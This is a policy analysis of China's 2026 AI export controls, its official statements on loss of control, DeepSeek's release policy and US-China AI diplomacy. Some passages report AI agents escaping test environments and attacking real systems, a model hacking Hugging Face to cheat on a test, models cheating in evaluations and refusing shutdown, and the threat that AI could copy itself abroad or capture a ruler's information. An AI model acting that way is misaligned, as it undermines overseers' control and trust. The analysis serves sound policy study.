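Registration does not seem hard. On 22 October, six days after the rule took effect, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to publish models openly and license them for use overseas. Officials had an interest in reassuring foreign customers, so they may have processed these two registrations unusually quickly. But DeepSeek would have been the natural choice if Beijing had wanted to make an example of a lab that publishes its weights.

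The public comment period closed on 15 November, but the draft did not become final immediately. Akin, an American law firm, noted on 20 November in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that the scope of the controls and the registration duty was still unsettled. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, also treats the final scope as undecided, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, describes the measures as a proposal. The ministries could still narrow the exemptions or change how automatic licences work.

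### No ceiling on the models

A lab can exceed the threshold of 2 trillion parameters without breaking any rule, so the threshold is not a capability limit. Moonshot had already exceeded it in July 2026 with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) welcomed the model as the world's largest open-source model and a new step forward for Chinese AI. The newspaper belongs to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which signed the draft controls three months later. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

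The controls could still slow the labs indirectly. Bloomberg judged them likely to hamper development because labs are training ever larger models and would find it harder to ship them abroad. Losing foreign licensing income leaves a lab with less to spend on its next training run, and publishing less means it gets less help from outside developers. ChinaTalk calls openness the "secret sauce" of Chinese AI because it has earned the labs trust and users around the world.

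The exemptions make a large effect unlikely, because labs could still charge foreign users for API access and publish their weights. Companies that want to install private copies of their best models for foreign banks, manufacturers or governments have the most to lose. Even their losses depend on how often officials refuse a licence, which nobody will know until the system is running.

### Restraint, a national asset or a bargaining chip

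The best evidence that Beijing is aiming for restraint is the proposed ban on exporting AI that writes malicious code and copies itself. Beijing would give up sales of a dangerous technology, at least partly because no one could control how buyers used it. The autumn's cuts to the hacking abilities of released Chinese models also suggest restraint, although the proposed ban probably prompted them.

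The rest of the draft fits poorly with a policy of restraint. A model can drop out of the top ten within a month because competitors have improved, without becoming any less dangerous. The ministry has also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. Regulators might use a ranking as a rough guide to which models pose new and poorly understood risks, but a ranking is a much better measure of commercial value.

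Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said the controls were meant to protect national security and keep core technologies from leaving China. This explanation covers much more of what Beijing has done since 2025. Travel curbs keep engineers and their knowledge in China, the Manus order kept a promising company out of American ownership, and state investment gives a lab money it might otherwise have sought abroad. The entries for chip design and solar manufacturing have little to do with dangerous AI, but they make sense if the aim is to protect industries in which China is strong.

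A government that regarded model weights as a national treasure would be unlikely to let companies publish them with an automatic licence, as Beijing does. But openness may serve the same national interest, because foreign developers who build on Chinese models come to depend on Chinese companies. The engineers, the training methods and the ownership of the lab stay in China even when the weights do not. The leadership may also be undecided. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is still letting models out but is making clear that it can stop them.

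Thorbecke's point also fits the idea that the controls are for bargaining. Beijing used the catalogue this way in 2020, when it added algorithms after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. The addition gave Beijing a say in any sale. ChinaTalk describes the recent catalogue as a "toolbox of weaponizable dependencies". Most additions in the past several years have been methods for processing and manufacturing rare earths, magnets and battery materials. Other countries are now trying to depend less on China for rare earths, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) concludes that regulators are searching for new sources of leverage. It also suggests that Washington is not the only target, since separate controls on tunnel-boring machines from the same week would hurt India most.

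AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, likewise connects the proposal to competition with Washington, although the ministry said it was not directed at any country. But AI models are a weaker bargaining chip than rare earths, because a factory needs new magnets every month, while a developer who has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it whatever Beijing decides. Beijing can threaten to withhold only models that Chinese labs have not yet published, and the threat is credible only while those models are among the best or cheapest available.

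Protecting a national asset is the most convincing explanation for these measures, though a government can easily use a protected asset for bargaining too. Both aims give Beijing a reason not to slow its labs down, because more powerful models are more valuable to keep and more useful in a negotiation. If Beijing traded the export controls away, foreigners would get easier access to Chinese models, but the labs could still make them as powerful as before.

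## Chinese official statements and rules on losing control of AI

The October draft of the export rules would stop Chinese labs from exporting AI that copies itself or escapes from test environments, but would let them build such systems at home. This gap is surprising if, as some writers believe, a one-party state has more to fear from uncontrollable AI than anyone else.

### Why an autocrat might fear AI most

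In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari made the best-known case that an AI could take over a dictatorship more easily than a democracy. An AI trying to take over the United States would have to get past the president, Congress, the courts, the state governors and the press. In a dictatorship it would need to manipulate only the leader, who distrusts his colleagues and seldom hears criticism from them. Harari's example is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who moved to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what information reached him. An AI that summarised intelligence reports and flagged disloyal officials could gain the same hold over a modern ruler.

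This is a weakness in China's system. Xi has concentrated a great deal of power, and few officials can safely tell him that his information is wrong. But an AI could capture him this way only if he let it choose what he reads, and a suspicious leader may be especially unlikely to do that. He also hears from several competing organisations, including the MSS, the police, the army and the Party's discipline inspectors. Officials in each would gain from exposing another's false reports.

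Harari's argument also gives a leader little reason to limit the labs, because he could keep AI out of his own work and out of decisions about promotions and arrests while letting companies train models of any size. Beijing seems fairly relaxed even about AI in government. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) reports that the government's AI+ plan promotes AI in law enforcement, public safety and cyberspace governance. Most of that work is done far below the Politburo, but leaders who shared Harari's fear would probably have been more cautious about letting the security services use AI.

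Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, claims to have put a blunter version to Chinese leaders when he visited Beijing at the end of May 2023. In the following weeks he told American audiences he had warned senior officials that if China built a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, it would be in charge of the country instead of the Party. He thought the officials had taken the warning seriously and that China would start to regulate AI.

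Musk is the only source for this conversation. He had reasons to present himself as someone Beijing listens to, since Tesla depends heavily on its Shanghai factory and he was about to launch xAI. The public record gives his account little support. The CAC had published its draft rules on chatbots seven weeks before he arrived, so China had already started to regulate AI. The final rules, issued in July, no longer covered research, the area that anyone worried about superintelligence would have most wanted to regulate.

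Musk's reasoning could be sound even if the meeting went differently. The Party intends to rule indefinitely, whereas elected leaders expect to leave office one day, so the Party should give more weight than they do to a small chance of losing everything.

However, an autocrat may also trust his power to switch a system off. The party-state runs the electricity grid and can send police into any data centre without asking a judge. Leaders whose officials cut off every Bitcoin mine in Sichuan in one night may think they could do the same to an AI that misbehaved. They would be wrong if the system had copied itself to computers abroad or hidden what it was doing. But as long as they believed they could shut it down, they would see little need to give up powerful models in advance.

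### What leaders and regulators have said

The standard official phrase is that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable". Xi used it at a Politburo study session in October 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so it cannot have started as a response to today's models. In June 2026, People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, was still quoting his words from that session, in an article that called AI a "key variable" in national security.

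The Chinese word for "controllable", *kekong*, is also part of a set phrase for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. Xi used both senses at the April 2025 study session, when he called for AI hardware and software that China could control and for AI that was safe. The term *shikong* ("loss of control") and references to "human control" are less ambiguous, so they are better evidence of concern about AI itself.

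The table lists the main documents and speeches since 2024.

| Date | Source | Key words | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024 | Central Committee resolution on reform | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | Officials, who must build the systems |
| February 2025 | National emergency plan | Names AI security as a risk | Ministries and local governments |
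| April 2025 | Xi at the Politburo study session | "unprecedented" risks; "safe, reliable and controllable" | Officials, as an instruction |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | "preventing loss of control" | Nobody |
| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law takes effect | Stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision | The state |
| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents from three agencies | "operational loss of control" | Developers, in general terms |
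| July 2026 | Xi at the World AI Conference | AI must always be "under human control" | Nobody |
| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Asks whether AI will outrun human control | Nobody |

The resolution of July 2024 carries the most political weight, because the Central Committee adopted it at a plenum that set the direction of reform for five years. Its clause on AI safety is in the chapter on national security, near measures on disasters, food and drugs, and biological hazards, while a clause on managing generative AI is in the chapter on culture. The drafters seem to have treated dangerous AI and politically harmful content as separate problems, which suggests that some leaders had technical accidents in mind. But the resolution gives no details about the "oversight system" for AI safety, which could be anything from a testing institute to another censorship office.

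The emergency plan sets out what officials should do when something goes wrong. It may help them disconnect a dangerous system, but it does not call for restraint in building one. This fits the idea that autocrats rely on being able to shut AI systems down.

Xi's remarks of April 2025 bind officials more than their form suggests, since ministries treat what he says at such sessions as instructions. He asked them to write laws and set up systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) leads with other priorities, including self-reliance, practical applications and mobilising resources nationwide. Commentators followed that emphasis. In *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, an opinion article on Huanqiu, Zhang Xin quoted Xi's line about unprecedented risks and listed seven of them, with loss of control last, after algorithmic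 bias, data abuse, privacy leaks, deepfakes, job losses and ethical lapses.

One earlier statement concerned the state's own use of AI. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government gave the other a way to verify this. The commitment was also easy to make, since neither wanted to hand that decision to a computer.

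### The safety frameworks

The AI Safety Governance Framework gives loss of control more space than any of the leaders' speeches do. TC260, the standards committee that also worked on the chatbot rules, has published a version every September since 2024. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) reports that version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025 and that research institutes and leading companies helped draft it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, notes that the CAC guided the work and that China's computer emergency response centre released the text jointly with TC260.

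Since its first version, the framework has included the possibility that advanced AI could obtain resources on its own, copy itself and seek power. Few governments had published anything so explicit by 2024. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. But labs are not legally required to follow the framework. The Carnegie Endowment values it as a sign of how Chinese specialists think about AI, and as a possible preview of technical standards and regulation.

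TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further, stating in its preface that AI is already showing signs of accelerating its own improvement. The preface calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control. Yet the chapter on principles opens by calling innovation and development the "first priority", and the principle on loss of control is the last of five.

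The new version also includes practical instructions for AI agents. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean analysis, the framework advises organisations to manage an agent rather like an employee, by giving it an identity and the fewest permissions it needs, having a person approve risky actions, and cancelling its credentials when they retire it. The drafters also discuss models that cheated in evaluations and refused orders to shut down. The instructions are sensible precautions for a company that uses agents, but they would do much less to contain a system that was trying to evade them.

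OhmyNews notes that the framework covers much more than American debates about dangerous AI. It includes illegal content that threatens ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity. It also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI, because they can cut off supplies. A reader can therefore use it to support almost any view of Beijing's priorities. Its passages on loss of control are specific enough to show that Chinese experts take the problem seriously, but they do not show how much priority the leadership gives it.

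Senior officials became more direct in 2026. In May the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a policy that named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that the policy tells developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and says users should keep the final say over decisions. The article mentions no test that an agent must pass and no penalty for failing, though the policy sounds binding.

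On 17 July Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic document, had used the same phrase in October 2023, so what was new was Xi saying it himself. He also said that as AI advanced faster, governments had to complete their safeguards against loss of control in good time. Two days later, Xinhua said in a commentary that the aim was not to put shackles on AI.

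The commentary also listed steps China had taken to keep AI under control, including the amended Cybersecurity Law, the regulations on deepfakes and generative AI, and several standards. The law's article on AI describes what the state will do and sets no duties for labs, while the regulations are mostly about content. The commentary would have been an obvious place to mention a binding rule against runaway AI if China had one.

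In the same speech, Xi called for encouraging open source (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?*). Nobody can shut down a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a leader who was thinking hard about losing control might have added an exception for the most powerful models.

The CAC official Wang Lihong gave the strongest warning on 1 September, at a press conference for the national cybersecurity week. Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) lists the five AI risks she named. The second was that leaps in AI ability were overturning traditional cybersecurity and that "extreme loss-of-control risk" was emerging. She cited recent cases in which agents at leading technology companies had escaped their test environments during safety evaluations and attacked real systems. The other four were technical flaws that make AI unreliable, agents with too much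 access to a user's computer, misuse, and the "technological hegemony" of certain countries.

Two weeks later, the foreign ministry repeated Xi's words about safeguards almost exactly, a day after its spokesman had complained of "fearmongering" (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026; CNA, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). Chinese officials were now willing to acknowledge the danger publicly, but they still had not told labs to do anything specific about it.

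### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in the CAC's magazine on 13 September 2026, twelve days after Wang's press conference. He named six risks. Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, etnet's *國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026) and HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* quote them at length:

1. **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict, which threatens the political system and its ideology.
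2. **Cyberattacks.** AI makes it much easier and cheaper to attack critical infrastructure. His examples are Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. **Spying and leaks.** Some Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products, and large amounts of data leave the country.
4. **Monopoly.** Certain countries use blacklists, export controls and closed models to keep others from catching up.
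5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and poisoned data may reinforce prejudice, automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible, and the law cannot keep up.
6. **War.** AI is turning from a supporting tool into a key actor on the battlefield, as Chen thinks it did in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

Loss of control is not one of the six dangers Chen uses as headings. The risk to social governance comes closest, since nobody fully controls an opaque system whose decisions no one answers for. But in that section Chen worries about prejudice, public distrust and outdated law, not an AI that resists its operators. He may mention runaway AI elsewhere in the essay, but a passing remark would not give it the same weight as the six.

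Most of the dangers on the list come from other people, especially foreign governments and their intelligence services. For example, China's critical infrastructure is at risk because Americans have built powerful hacking tools. Leaders who see AI this way will want stronger Chinese models to defend the country, and Chen calls for more research on chips, software and the basic principles of AI.

Chen's other proposals would help the state monitor the industry. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists a supervision platform, stronger security reviews, and laws on AI research, development, application and oversight. A law covering research could regulate the labs' internal work in a way the 2023 measures do not. Chen does not say that such a law should limit what the labs train.

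*La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Le Grand Continent, 2026), a French translation with commentary, concludes that the Party worries mostly about what AI could do to its control of politics. But Chen is an intelligence minister, so he would be expected to write about foreign enemies. He may have been describing his ministry's share of the problem and leaving accidents to the CAC, whose official had just spoken about them.

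This is probably partly true, but Chen did not present the essay as a view from one ministry. In Cowhig's translation, he begins by setting out eight aspects of Xi's thinking on AI, including that innovation should be the driving force and security the baseline. He also ranks well above Wang, who is deputy head of a bureau. Her warning shows that concern about loss of control exists within the regulator, but Chen's essay suggests that this concern had not yet become a standard part of how the Party's security leadership talks about AI.

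Some people in Party institutions do make the connection. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, uses the possibility of a "Chernobyl accident" in AI to argue for safety thresholds and worst-case planning. He was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. The comparison is pointed coming from a Chinese Communist, because the 1986 disaster badly damaged trust in the Soviet party-state. His article is a scholarly proposal with no official standing.

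### DeepSeek's release policy

The most specific commitment on loss of control so far comes from a company, DeepSeek, which published a summary of its policy on systemic risks on 3 December 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. According to the business news site Inc. Russia (2026), it has three levels, which DeepSeek assigns separately in each risk area.

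| Level | How the model compares with others in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open models | Standard checks |
| L2 | Equal to or better than the leading open models, but behind the best closed ones | Further risk assessment and approval by the company's ethics committee; release may be in stages |
| L3 | Equal to or better than the leading closed models | The company must show a sufficient margin of safety |

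If DeepSeek cannot show that margin for an L3 model, it may delay the release, publish a different version or remove some of the model's abilities. It can still offer the model through its website or programming interface, because it approves each channel separately. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that the company will test models without the protections of its online service, which downloaded copies lack. These tests close a gap in China's chatbot rules.

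The policy is a considerable change for DeepSeek. The company did not appear to have run any safety tests before releasing its V3.2 model in December 2025, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. In July 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that open source was an unshakeable principle and that even the most powerful models would be open, according to AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*.

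But the commitment is loose, because DeepSeek decides what counts as a sufficient margin and its own staff and committee apply the test. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and the emerging international debate. Kommersant's *DeepSeek ограничит выпуск ИИ-моделей с открытым кодом* adds that DeepSeek will not necessarily withhold any model.

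The levels also depend on what rivals have published. A model that would be L3 today could be L1 in a year, with the same abilities, if rivals had published stronger ones by then. This makes some sense, because withholding a model does little good when hackers can download a better one. But a race between labs would loosen DeepSeek's limits as models became more dangerous. The top-ten test in the draft export controls has the same weakness.

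Actualno considers the policy a direct result of a sharp change of attitude in China over the past year, which it attributes to models beginning to act on their own and to TC260 publishing Framework 3.0. The timing fits, but European law may have mattered as much. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the same four dangers as "systemic risks" and calls for companies to publish summaries of their safety policies, so a Chinese lab that wants European customers has a good reason to produce a document of this kind.

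DeepSeek may also have had commercial motives. A company that keeps its best model on its own servers can charge everyone who uses it, and Inc. Russia expects businesses to become more dependent on DeepSeek's cloud if the weights stay private. New investors would welcome that. The safety concerns may still be sincere, but when DeepSeek first withholds an L3 model, it will be hard to tell whether safety or commercial motives explain the decision, especially if the company keeps selling access to the model.

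Other labs have taken smaller or vaguer steps, including the autumn's cuts to hacking abilities. In 2024 Zhipu signed an international set of safety commitments in Seoul, whose signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. Later that year 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge to test their models and protect their systems. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with warning levels and red lines for dangerous abilities. It wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing and Singapore.

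Of these promises, only the Seoul commitments clearly cover the decision to train a model. They are voluntary, and no Chinese agency enforces them. Industry practice also falls well short of the pledges. According to Actualno, the research company SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. The 857 models may include many small variants that need little testing, but the share is still very low.

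Outside testers have generally found that leading Chinese models are close to American ones in ability but have much weaker safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

### Why so few warnings have become rules

Fear of losing control of AI has not yet led China to set a binding limit on what its labs may train. No published rule specifically forbids a company from building a model that can copy itself or deceive its operators, as long as the company keeps the model in-house. By contrast, within months of ChatGPT's release, the Cyberspace Administration of China drafted binding rules on what chatbots may say.

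One explanation is that regulators do not yet know what to test. A rule against forbidden speech is easy to enforce because officials can ask a chatbot 1,000 questions and count the bad answers. No simple test shows whether an agent would evade its operators when it detected no monitoring. Wang Zhiwei, of a technical centre under the CAC, told state media in September that China still lacked regular professional testing of safety guardrails and of poisoned training data, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

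Hu Naying makes a similar point about autonomous behaviour in an article in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026). Hu works on AI safety at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. CAICT's tests found that some frontier models would exceed their authority and attack real systems under certain conditions. Hu thinks the recent incidents do not prove that AI is generally out of control, but admits that China's methods for evaluating dangerous autonomy need work.

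Another explanation is that Chinese companies and officials think the danger is further off for them than for the Americans. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating. He said developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks", according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). If many leaders agree with him, they have a reason to postpone any limit until China has caught up.

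The evidence for his view is getting weaker. The Korea Times reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment, and that a paper co-written by Liang describes agents' behaviour as potentially "untrustworthy". Wang Lihong and Hu also treat the danger as present, although most of their examples come from American labs.

A more hopeful reading is that the rules are coming. According to OhmyNews, the framework shapes national standards, the standards shape rules for each industry, and companies then adopt those rules. The chatbot standard developed in much this way, but its warning about AI that deceives people or copies itself dropped out of the main text before the national version appeared.

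The mandatory national standard on agent safety will be the best test of this reading. Chinese officials were still drafting it in September, and Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. Companies must obey a mandatory standard, whereas the one for chatbots is only recommended. It matters a lot whether the new standard covers agents that labs use only internally, because the escapes that Wang described happened while companies were evaluating their own models.

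Hu's proposals would go further. They include independent tests of highly autonomous models before release, and clear responsibility for high-risk training and testing. The second proposal would be the first Chinese rule on loss of control to cover training, if the government adopted it. But it would only assign responsibility for a dangerous training run, so a lab that accepted the responsibility could still go ahead.

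## Beijing's response to calls for a slowdown in 2026

While Chinese regulators were still drafting their rules on AI agents, people inside the leading American labs began publicly calling for AI development to slow down. Chinese officials soon faced the question of whether to do the same.

### What the American labs asked for

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading labs signed an open letter urging the US government to help "pace" the industry. In *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, Hajdari (2026) links the letter to news the week before that an OpenAI model had hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to cheat on a test.

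In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei tied any American slowdown to the size of the lead over China, so he wanted democracies to keep that lead "as large as possible". He also backed limits on exporting advanced chips to China, according to Mint. These limits did not need China's consent, and they would hold Chinese labs back while American labs used some of their lead to work on safety.

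Donald Trump repeatedly rejected calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown could help China get ahead, as Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports. Nobody with authority over the American labs had offered a mutual slowdown, so Chinese leaders were not turning down an actual deal when they dismissed the idea. Their response is therefore weaker evidence of Beijing's intentions than it seems.

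### How Beijing replied

The Chinese foreign ministry called the American warnings "fearmongering". When a reporter asked whether China's AI industry threatened the United States, the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" would make it harder for countries to cooperate on regulating AI. The Global Times, a Party-run newspaper, called Amodei's plan to contain China's AI an "unrealistic delusion", according to Mint. Chen Yixin's essay on the dangers of AI came out the same week.

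Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, interprets this as a refusal to slow down. But Guo and the Global Times were attacking a plan to hold China back, and may have been rejecting only that plan. Neither discussed a slowdown that would bind both countries equally in these remarks.

China's other diplomacy that summer supports the broader reading. On 17 July Xi launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body with 29 founding countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia but no major Western democracy. Alongside his call for open-source AI, he promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. He was offering these governments faster access to AI. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said the Trump administration wanted an AI summit because it feared China was gaining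 the upper hand.

Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In October 2025 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, signed an international statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. In April 2026 Chinese researchers joined American ones at an event where Senator Bernie Sanders called for international coordination on AI safety, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. Yao and Zhang are respected in China, but they do not run its leading labs. The founders who run those labs seem to have stayed out of the argument, and Amodei's version of a slowdown would have left them with fewer chips.

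### What the two governments agreed

China accepted several commitments on AI between 2024 and 2026. Some are in writing, while others are known from what one official said afterwards.

| Date | Commitment | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | People, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts from both governments |
| May 2026 | The two governments will hold talks on AI | Chinese foreign ministry statement |
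| September 2026 | Regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet; China confirmed the channel |
| November 2026 | Xi calls for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control | Xinhua's account of his remarks |
| November 2026 | People must be involved in major military decisions that use AI | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a television interview |

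The two governments held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under Joe Biden, and the nuclear statement followed in Lima that November. Nothing comparable happened under Trump until he visited Beijing in May 2026. He said on leaving that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". On the Chinese side, Guo said only that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said the aim was to share best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from non-state actors, a goal both governments could pursue while racing each other.

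At the September summit in Washington, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says both governments announced the channel, but it found no major breakthroughs.

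The two governments published separate accounts that differ even on terminology. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, a Chinese spokesperson said China respected the wording the American side had adopted, which stops short of agreeing to it. Because the accounts differ on such a small point, an unwritten promise about weapons deserves considerable caution.

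On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese version is vaguer. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says that both countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, but he doesn't mention the military.

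Bessent, who was presenting the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements, may have turned this general phrase into a military rule, or the presidents may have agreed on something that Beijing preferred not to publish. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, which gives it a reason to avoid a strict rule. Until a Chinese official repeats the promise, it is safer to treat it as Bessent's account.

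The incident channel could be useful even if the two governments agree on nothing else. If an agent that a Chinese lab was testing broke into an American power company, Washington might take this for an attack by the Chinese state, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. But Beijing can only send that message if it knows what happened. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". In October, after American researchers noticed Tencent-linked agents seeking information from a map app, Tencent said the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting.

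The leaders were supposed to work out the channel's details in Shenzhen, according to Khaleej Times. The Global Times account of the meeting does not mention it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

None of these commitments limits what a lab may train. Washington is also partly responsible for this. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’* that on the morning of the September summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. The Chinese readout of the talks was a little warmer towards cooperation, quoting Xi as saying that the two countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. But misuse is about what people do with a model after a lab has built it.

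### The American limits on rented computing

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its export controls on chips. Chinese companies have been unable to buy the best American chips legally since 2022, so many rented time on them in data centres abroad, mostly in South-East Asia. A rule of October 2023 barred exports of chips "for an entity" based in China, but did not make clear whether this covered renting. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that runs export controls, now claims the old rule banned renting all along.

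The new rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. BIS (2026) said that it would stop companies from getting around existing controls through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works:

- Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo.
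- Linked data centres count as one, so a Chinese lab cannot stay under the limit by splitting a training run between connected sites.
- Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
- Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying American company.

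The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

This is enough for experiments, or for running a finished model for a modest number of users, but far too little for training a leading one. At full speed, 750 such chips perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. At that rate, they would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold in Beijing's own draft export controls, and real training runs never reach full speed.

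China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule. *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes developers as worried. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, said that the rule and American efforts to stop Chinese labs from copying the outputs of American models amounted to a short-term "total lockdown". Companies that build products on existing models expected little trouble, because few of them train their own.

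The rule reduces what Beijing could gain from restraint. A government that agrees to slow its labs normally wants something in return, and the most valuable thing Washington could offer is access to chips. Washington tightened that access just as the two presidents were about to discuss AI safety. Chinese labs will now train more slowly whether or not Beijing agrees to a slowdown, so Beijing has less to offer and less reason to expect anything in return.

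The rule also strengthens the case for Chinese chips. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba told investors that they expected labs to rely on them more, and DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei's. Beijing was already willing to forgo some American chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told the largest technology companies to stop buying one of the chips that Nvidia made for China. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s, although Washington would license them, and he attributed this to China's wish to build its own. He has an interest in playing down the sales, but if he is right, Beijing has accepted slower progress at its labs to avoid depending on American suppliers, and may accept further delays.

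### Whether a slowdown would trap China or help it

Chinese leaders who expect the United States to keep limiting their access to chips have good reason to distrust a slowdown. Suppose, for illustration, that American labs are eight months ahead and pause for five months. If Chinese labs keep working at full speed, the lead shrinks to three months. If chip limits halve their speed, the lead shrinks only to five and a half months, then grows by half a month for every month after the American labs restart. Five months after the restart, the lead is back to eight months and still growing.

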